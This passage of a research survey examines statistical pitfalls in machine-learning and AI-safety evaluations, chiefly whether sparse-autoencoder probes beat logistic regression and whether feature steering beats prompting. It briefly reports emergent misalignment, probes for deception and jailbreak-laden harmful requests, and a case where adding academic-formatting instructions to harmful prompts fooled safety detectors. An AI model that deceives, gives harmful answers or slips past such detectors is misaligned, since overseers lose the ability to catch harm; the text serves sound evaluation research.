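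Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 small datasets drawn from a letter-recognition collection, using tests that should raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The uncorrected test raised false alarms at a rate they call "ridiculously high", while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below. Their value for ρ is an approximation. It assumes that the score depends on which examples are in the evaluation set but not on which ones the model was trained on, so the correction can be too large or too small for a particular method.

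### How much does the seed matter?

A new seed produces a different model even when the split is fixed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of settings all markedly affected benchmark results. Ideally, researchers would rerun the whole procedure many times, but this often takes too much computation.

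The same problem affects research on AI safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models on harmless questions and answers. They repeated each run with five seeds and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though some of this gap came from randomness in the models' answers. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe with every seed. But if someone tested a new defence with one run and the share fell from 82% to 73%, a different seed could account for the improvement.

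*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The insecure version was significantly worse in two of the 12 models with one seed and in five with the other. The seeds disagree less than these counts suggest, because the three extra models also shifted in the harmful direction with the first seed, by about a third to three-fifths as much as with the second. Still, a researcher who ran only one seed would have called the effect either rare or fairly common, depending on the seed.

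Probe scores also vary with the seed, especially on data unlike the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how far a language model's answers can be trusted, scoring them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a new type of task, one probe's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across five seeds on a single dataset, and 0.05 when averaged over three datasets. The main results use only one seed. The paper justifies this by showing that performance declines in a similar way with every seed. That is reasonable for a large decline, but not for a small gap between two methods. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are each run once with independent seeds, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.07 from the seeds alone.

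In other cases the seed hardly matters. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe for dishonesty had an average AUC of 0.996 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.002. But scores so close to 1 have little room to vary.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of seeds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 seeds for each design, and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Compared with a middling seed, this lowered the test error by an average of 0.008 across designs, and by only 0.003 for the median design. The choice of design mattered much more. With a middling seed, the error was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design.

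Kramár and colleagues also estimated how often one design would beat another if each used the best of 100 seeds. Their three leading designs beat the linear probes in almost every comparison, but their selected design beat the other two only 51% and 48% of the time. This procedure gives both designs the same chance to benefit from a lucky seed, but it does not account for chance variation in the evaluation examples.

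### The best of ten

Suppose a researcher tries ten variants of a probe that differ in layer, settings and seed, and the true AUC of every variant is 0.80. On 50 positive and 50 negative examples, each measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.045. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best variant will score about

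0.80 + 1.54 × 0.045 = 0.87

An equally good baseline tested only once will score 0.80 on average. The new method appears to lead by 0.07 only because the researcher picked its best result.

This is the worst case, because variants tested on the same examples have correlated errors. If the correlation between the errors is r, the expected exaggeration in the best-scoring variant's result is multiplied by √(1 − r). The table shows how much that variant's score overstates its true performance.

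| Variants tried | Independent errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.050 |

The exaggeration also shrinks as the evaluation set grows. With 500 examples of each class, the best of ten variants with independent errors would look only about 0.02 better than it is.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the variant on separate validation data and then scoring it once on the test data. Kramár and colleagues chose their seeds this way, and note that the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had chosen. Picking seeds by test score would have made their probes look better than they were.

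*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied probes trained to tell whether a language model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC among 2,000 probes. A standard wording had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the standard wording. Choosing the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

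Some of the extra gain may be real, because the second approach allowed a different probe for each dataset, and different kinds of deception may well need different probes. To check, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% if the choice had been random, so the choice does carry over to new examples to some extent. But much of the gain may be luck on one dataset, where choosing the best probe raised the AUC from 0.565 to 0.727 even though the rankings on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20.

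The chosen probe's AUC on the half not used to choose it would be a fairer measure of the gain. The abstract describes the 0.108 gain as the result of an after-the-fact analysis, but the conclusion presents it as an improvement the researchers achieved.

### Leakage

Choosing a variant by its evaluation score is a form of leakage, and choosing predictors using all the data can inflate the score even more. For example, a researcher could give each of 336 people 1,000 random numbers as predictors, keep the ten that correlate best with the outcome among all 336 people, split the data 70/30 and fit a regression to the training part. By a rough calculation, the regression would have an AUC above 0.7 on the evaluation part, although its true AUC is 0.5, because the researcher chose the ten predictors partly for their chance correlation with the outcome in that part.

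Gong and colleagues appear to have made this mistake, because they describe selecting their predictors before splitting the data. The effect was probably small, since they had fewer than 20 candidate predictors and several were strongly related to regret.

The main study of leakage is Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. They count eight types:

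- The researchers have no separate evaluation set.
- They prepare the training and evaluation data together, for example when filling in missing values.
- They choose predictors on all the data.
- The same example appears in both parts.
- A predictor gives the answer away, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs.
- A model that is supposed to predict the future is tested on data from before its training data.
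- The two parts are related, for instance because they contain different scans of the same patient.
- The evaluation set is unrepresentative, for example because the researchers left out borderline cases.

The last type is "leakage" only in a broad sense, but it also makes scores too high. A study of probes could easily commit the seventh error by putting prompts built from one template in both the training and evaluation sets.

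Kapoor and Narayanan treat the figure of 294 as a lower bound. It does not show how common leakage is, because they looked for reviews that had found errors. Their own case study is more informative. They examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had published their code and data, and found leakage in four, which were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of these papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

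Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the flaw and reran the comparison on the same data, so their result is stronger evidence about cause than the 2019 medical review could provide. Leakage raised the scores of simple models too, but complex models gained more because they fit spurious patterns more easily. But the sample is only four papers in one field, so it cannot show how often leakage explains complex models' advantage elsewhere.

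### What researchers choose to report

Researchers can also mislead readers by running many analyses and reporting the most favourable, even if the calculations are correct. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, looked for signs of this in 62 cancer studies from 2019. In 15 of them (24%), the results did not match the methods section. Thirteen had added analyses that the methods section did not mention, including comparisons between machine learning and regression. Of the other two, one reported only two of its five planned algorithms, and the other reported only the "most robust" of four models.

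The count of 15 is probably too low. None of the 62 studies had an available protocol, so Dhiman and colleagues could only compare the results with the methods section, which researchers can write after seeing the results. A team that tried five models but described only two in both sections would have passed this check.

The claims often went further than the evidence. Of 36 studies that built more than one model, 32 compared their models in the discussion, but none of these had stated the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would need. Thirty-two studies compared their models with those from earlier papers, and 19 of them declared their own model better, but only one of the 32 had tested an earlier model on its own data. Dhiman and colleagues also judged that 35 of the 62 papers (56%) used words such as "superior" or "accurate" without justification. That figure is partly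 subjective, unlike the counts of missing protocols and unplanned comparisons.

In a much larger study, *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of selection in 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers, including the ends of confidence intervals. Medical papers often call an AUC "acceptable" above 0.7, "excellent" above 0.8 and "outstanding" above 0.9, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis. If nobody aimed for the cut-offs, the number of values should change smoothly as AUC increases. Instead, there were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below.

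Researchers seem largely responsible for this pattern. Journals could also cause it by rejecting papers with an AUC of 0.79, but White and colleagues found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact. Researchers could raise a score above a threshold such as 0.8 by trying several random splits and keeping the best, removing patients who are hard to predict, or testing different ways to fill in missing data. The study cannot identify which papers' scores were raised this way or how far those scores are from the truth. The clusters show that selection is common, but not that it usually has a large effect, since moving an AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 adds only 0.02.

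Choosing test questions after seeing the answers can change a result substantially. Schreiber and Goldstein point to an example in the study that first reported emergent misalignment. Its main test used eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The model gave misaligned answers in both sets, but the hand-picked questions made them look more than three times as common.

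## Do sparse autoencoders beat logistic regression at detecting concepts?

Sparse autoencoders usually do not beat logistic regression at detecting concepts. In the largest comparison, which covered 113 datasets, adding them to a set of standard methods brought no overall gain. In the most promising exception, the advantage shrank by more than half once the baseline had the same information. This is the closest parallel in AI safety to the medical reviews, because both use logistic regression as the baseline and AUC as the main measure. The medical reviews compare different models, such as a random forest and a regression, that can use the same measurements, whereas here both sides usually fit a logistic regression, one to raw activations and the other to the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from them.

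### Why researchers expected an advantage

A single number in a language model's activations rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than an activation vector has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction across many numbers, and the directions overlap. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover these directions, one per feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

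If a sparse autoencoder already has a feature for bioweapons, a detector for questions about bioweapons should need few labelled examples. A probe on raw activations has to learn thousands of weights from those examples, while a sparse probe, which uses only a few of the autoencoder's features, might need a single weight and so has less room to overfit. A feature that really represents the concept should also keep working when the wording changes. And because the autoencoder learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, it could provide information that a small labelled dataset lacks.

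However, an autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately, so a sparse probe misses some of the information in them. With plenty of good data, a probe on the raw activations should therefore outperform a sparse probe. The open question was whether sparse probes would do better when the data are scarce or flawed.

### A toolkit with and without sparse probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about short texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. They ran every text through Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

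For the sparse probes, they passed these activations through public sparse autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. They ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. Five baselines used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on principal components, the few directions along which the activations vary most
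- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the most similar training examples
- XGBoost
- a small neural network

Each method got ten settings to choose from.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a set of methods, or "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the practitioner picks the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data and records its AUC on test data. The practitioner then repeats the process with sparse probes added to the set. The change in test AUC measures how much the sparse probes help. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while a sparse probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner switches to the sparse probe because its validation AUC is higher, and the test AUC falls by 0.02.

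This procedure prevents exaggerated results from trying many variants and reporting the one with the best test score. It also makes it easier for a specialised method to count as useful, because a method that is worse on average can still improve the toolkit if the validation data show when to use it.

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. We would expect a small fall if the sparse probes added little value, because every extra method is another chance for a lucky validation score. The low number of picks is more informative, because the toolkit seems to have held six sparse probes and five baselines. If all 11 had been equally good, and the luck in their validation scores independent, a sparse probe would have come first on about 62 tasks.

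The researchers had expected sparse probes to lose here, so they also created four kinds of difficulty:

- **Few examples:** they cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- **Unequal classes:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** on eight datasets, they tested the probes on altered texts, such as translations, or questions about cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

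With few examples or unequal classes, the sparse probes brought no meaningful gain at any level of difficulty, although the practitioner picked them on up to 40 datasets. Validation scores are misleading when the labels are wrong or the test data have shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression under those two conditions. The sparse probe showed no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted data. The evidence on shifted data is the thinnest because it comes from only eight datasets, with 300 test examples in each.

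In one of the eight tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature had learned something closer to a string of words than to the concept its description suggested.

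The researchers used the layer where the baselines did best, which may have put the sparse probes at a disadvantage. But they chose the type of autoencoder and the number of features partly by average test AUC, which helped the sparse probes. They repeated the main experiments on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

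### How pooling created an advantage

The result conflicted with an earlier, more encouraging one from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained detectors for harmful questions about biology. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of its value at the last token. On prompts written by a language model, the pooled features did as well as raw activations or slightly better. When those prompts were translated into other languages and encodings, the features had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. But the raw activations did better on prompts written by people. The researchers described their results as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

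The comparison favored features, even though they had max-pooled the raw activations as well, because max-pooling suits features much better. The highest value of a "pathogen" feature shows whether pathogens came up anywhere in the prompt. The highest value of a raw activation shows very little, because a concept is spread over many activations and their maxima come from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that raw activations pooled this way work poorly.

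They then reconstructed the apparent advantage in three steps:

1. When both sides used only the last token, sparse probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets.
2. When the sparse probes could pool over the whole text but the baselines still had only the last token, the sparse probes won on 19.6%.
3. When the baselines also got a suitable way to pool, the figure fell to 8.7%.

The better baseline was an attention-pooled probe. If xₜ stands for the activations at token t, its score for a text is

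score = Σₜ aₜ × (xₜ · v),  with  aₜ = e^(xₜ · q) / Σₛ e^(xₛ · q)

The vector v gives each token a score, as the weights of an ordinary probe would. The vector q determines how much each token counts, expressed as weights aₜ that add up to 1. Training sets both vectors, so the probe can learn to give most of the weight to the one sentence in a long prompt that mentions a pathogen.

The second step has the same flaw as comparing a random forest that uses a blood test result with a regression that doesn't. A reader who saw only that step would conclude that sparse autoencoders win on one dataset in five.

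The percentages are less precise than they look, because they correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60. The drop in the last step is therefore a difference of five datasets, and a tiny win counts as much as a large one. Sparse probes also won more often in the third step than in the first, so pooling may have given them some real help. The evidence that the baselines usually win is much stronger, because they won on about 42 of the 46.

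In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say that several times they found a promising result for sparse autoencoders, looked for a stronger baseline, and saw the advantage disappear. They had published a more positive account a few months earlier, and they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to everyday safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. The training data had 4,046 prompts. The relevant test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from training and harmless tasks that contain harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital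 letters.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better than sparse probes on these unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe with few features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

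Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards some information. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, which is the usual kind of test, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues offer other possible reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to select the signal than the accidental patterns. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

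The baseline scored 0.999, which left no room for a meaningful improvement, so the experiment could show that sparse probes were worse but not that they were better. The team had decided that coming close to the baseline would count as encouraging, but the sparse probes fell just short of that.

After this and similar results from other groups, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in the method, but that it was not useless and they would keep it as a tool. The decision carries some weight because the team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and had released the public ones used in both studies, so any bias would have favored the method. But the two studies are not independent evidence, because they share two researchers, a family of models and a family of autoencoders.

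### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders with versions that should be much worse, whereas the studies discussed so far compared them with methods that might be better. In the weaker versions, one part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values, so that part could learn little or nothing. If the usual tests measure whether a dictionary has found real concepts, fully trained autoencoders should beat these versions easily.

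The trained autoencoders did little or no better than the partly random versions. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The trained versions scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. On probing, the trained versions scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.69. These scores are accuracies rather than AUCs, for a probe that uses only the best feature, and guessing would give 0.50. The editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact (the country Paris is in) without altering related facts. The trained versions scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73.

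These autoencoders had 73,728 features. With that many, some will separate any two groups of texts fairly well by chance, which explains the probing result. A decent score from the best feature is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has isolated the concept.

"Partly random" covers different restrictions, though, and the figures above seem to come from the mildest. In that version, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a turn of 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With directions that could not move at all, editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained autoencoders. When the encoder, which determines which texts activate each feature, was random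 instead, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The editing and interpretability tests can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from a very restricted one, but the probing test barely can. At one setting, an autoencoder with completely random directions scored 0.70 on probing, the same as the trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and not as a verdict on the method.

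### Tests with known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model uses, so researchers also build artificial activations from features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into vectors of 100 numbers and trained four autoencoder designs on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 71% of their variance. Yet one design recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features those three recovered were common ones, but a safety team may well be looking for a rare concept.

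Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic version with 16,384 features. Some of these tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. Features in the best autoencoder design averaged an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the concept each matched most closely. Logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974.

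Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a best case for sparse autoencoders because every concept is a direction in the activations, as the method assumes. That assumption therefore can't explain a failure here. But this is also a best case for logistic regression, which fits a direction too. The regression had labels for each concept, while the autoencoder had none and had to fit 16,384 concepts into 4,096 features. The gap of about 0.09 therefore reflects the lack of labels as much as poor design. Whether a gap of that size is acceptable depends on whether labels exist.

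### Finding what nobody thought to label

The main defence of sparse autoencoders starts from that point. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that probing is the wrong test because the researcher already knows the concept and supplies labelled examples of it. In discovery, the researcher hopes to find the concept, for instance an unsuspected trait that biases a model's decisions or a pattern in medical records that predicts an illness. Logistic regression cannot start without labels for the concept. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse for known concepts but argue that this is no reason to abandon them for unknown ones.

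Some of the best examples come from the critics' own work. Smith and colleagues noticed early on that one of the sparse autoencoder features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team fixed the data and doubts it would have found the problem with linear probes alone. The fix also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clue, so the comparison on harmful intent doesn't measure this benefit of sparse autoencoders.

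Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. It often didn't match the labels, and inspection showed that many of the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than logistic regression, which was trained on the faulty labels. Over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

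Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used such a discovery to fool their own detectors. One feature that counted towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting. When they added instructions of that kind, such as a request for an abstract with keywords, to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature-based detector and the one based on raw activations classified almost all of them as harmless. Phrases found by examining the raw activations worked far less well.

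This apparent win was again over a weak baseline. The researchers had looked for texts that produce high values in individual numbers of the raw activations, which mean little by themselves. It is better to look for the texts to which a whole probe responds most strongly, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A sparse feature had revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset.

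The baselines matched these discoveries, but only after the researchers knew what to look for. Kantamneni and Engels say the work was considerably easier with sparse autoencoders, partly because public websites already list and describe the features. They also doubt that the baseline would reveal a false clue that is only the second or third most important, because a probe gives one combined score, while a sparse autoencoder splits it into parts. They suggest a contest in which people try to find such problems in a short time. This would directly test whether sparse autoencoders help with discovery, whereas the existing evidence is a few examples that researchers chose to report.

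Smith and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders really capture a model's concepts, they should be good for something measurable today. This is the main reason to still test them on known concepts, since discoveries are hard to check and a plausible description of a feature can be wrong, as the living-room feature shows. But Smith and colleagues also say they have become less sure that even an ideal dictionary would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. A poor probing result is therefore evidence against sparse autoencoders as detectors, but only weak evidence against them as tools for exploration.

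### Can the positive results be reconciled?

Some researchers do report better detection of known concepts with sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on tasks such as recognising jailbreaks and toxic comments in several languages. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the features instead of a selected few. On toxic comments, this method had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the raw activations. The features were also better than the raw activations at predicting whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, and features from a small model predicted a larger model's answers nearly as well as the larger model's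 own features did.

These tasks matter for safety, and the method differs from that of Kantamneni and colleagues in ways that could give it an advantage. Keeping every feature avoids the risk of discarding useful ones. But the baseline used only the last token, while the features came from the whole text. The same mismatch accounted for over half of the sparse probes' wins in the second step of the pooling episode. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this objection and add that turning features into ones and zeros did not significantly help in their tests. As far as the published results show, nobody has tried a good way of pooling the raw activations across tokens on the toxicity data, so the lead of about 0.05 could be real, exaggerated or entirely due to the baseline's missing tokens.

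Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two papers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies up to October 2026. They conclude that the papers need not contradict each other, because they differ in data, feature selection, classifier and baseline. They warn against explaining the disagreement by pooling alone, since both papers tested pooled features. The comparison in Kantamneni and colleagues' paper shows that the choice of baseline matters in their set-up, but not that it explains Gallifant and colleagues' result. To find the cause, someone would have to hold the model, layer, data, labels and tuning budget constant and vary one other choice at a time.

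For now, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe to detect a known concept. They consider a sparse autoencoder more attractive when the same dictionary can serve many questions, when the aim is discovery, or when it has shown a clear advantage in precision or cost. Researchers also use sparse features to steer models, and that use needs its own baselines.

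## What happened when other safety methods met stronger comparisons?

Steering a language model with sparse features worked much worse than giving it a written instruction. Activation-based detectors did slightly better than good text-only detectors, though not in every study. In one study of training, results improved on the main test but not on separate audits.

### Steering against a written instruction

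Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers in each, with 500 concepts per layer from public descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The model had to respond to an ordinary request while the researchers steered it towards the concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

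score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A zero on any item makes the whole score zero, so a method cannot score well by making the model repeat "bridge" over and over.

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the request. Another baseline was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They tried 14 strengths for each steering method, using half of the requests to choose one and the other half to score it. Prompting had no such setting, so the tuning favoured the steering methods. They also tested how well most of the methods detected the same concepts.

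| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples. It came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698), but at two layers of the larger model it scored 0.630 and 0.401, while prompting scored about 1.07.

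The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods, so steering with a direction that separates two kinds of text does not necessarily change what the model writes. The high detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because logistic regression on word counts, which does not use the model's activations, scored only 0.026 below the linear probe.

Poor labels explain part of the sparse autoencoder's result. An automated process wrote the concept descriptions, and some were probably wrong or shallow. A feature with the wrong description steers the model towards something else and scores badly, while prompting follows the description itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they used labelled examples to pick the feature for each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917, but its steering score stayed low at 0.157.

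### Attempts to rescue sparse features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that make a model write about it. To find features that do, they amplified each one after a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), checked whether the expected words became more likely, and discarded features that had little effect. On the larger Gemma model, the steering score rose from AxBench's 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31.

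Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they ran their procedure without the filter, so much of this gain came from some other difference between the two set-ups. At layer 31, that difference accounted for three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench.

Filtering also changes the test, because the filtered score covers only the concepts whose features passed, while prompting's score of about 1.07 covers all 500. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how the average score changes with the share of concepts kept. On the smaller Gemma model, its filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than Arad and colleagues' filter, which implies that the older filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

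Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

Better labels clearly help, but the comparison with LoRA is uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were different. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Someone would have to run LoRA on the new labels to find out.

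Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This unfairness doesn't matter to a user who only wants different behaviour and can get it by writing a sentence in the prompt, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to understand the model, because successfully editing a feature is evidence that its label describes what it does.

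### A task where steering beat prompting

Prompting does not always perform best. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could answer in a chosen language regardless of the question's language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers.

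On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5. An instruction such as "Respond in German" scored 67.7 when written in English and 67.3 when written in the target language. The same difference method applied to sparse features scored 42.3.

The prompting baseline was fairly weak. The instruction was one fixed phrase, while the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each steering method. When the target language was English, the phrase scored only 7.1. The published scores for each language allow a partial check. If prompting could use the better of the two instructions in every language, its plain average would be about 70, compared with 82 for the difference method. (The published averages are a few points higher than plain averages of the 32 scores.) The difference method would still lead, although a better wording might close the gap.

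Prompting also scored higher in Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. In Maltese it scored 68.7 and the difference method scored 15.6, so an operator who chose a method by its overall average would serve Maltese speakers badly.

The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 shows that one complete procedure beat another, but not which part made the difference. Both methods use a difference between averages, but Lamsiyah and colleagues explain why the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse features. The raw version steers at layer 20 and the sparse version at layer 25, and public autoencoders exist for only five of the model's layers. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings on the benchmark itself. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may lose information when it reconstructs the activations, but they add the lost part back after the edit, so this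 loss is not a simple explanation for the gap.

### Reading activations or reading text

A probe can detect deception from a model's activations, but a second language model can often detect it from the conversation alone. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. High scores like these also don't show how much a detector gains from the activations, because one that reads only the text might also score well on the same examples.

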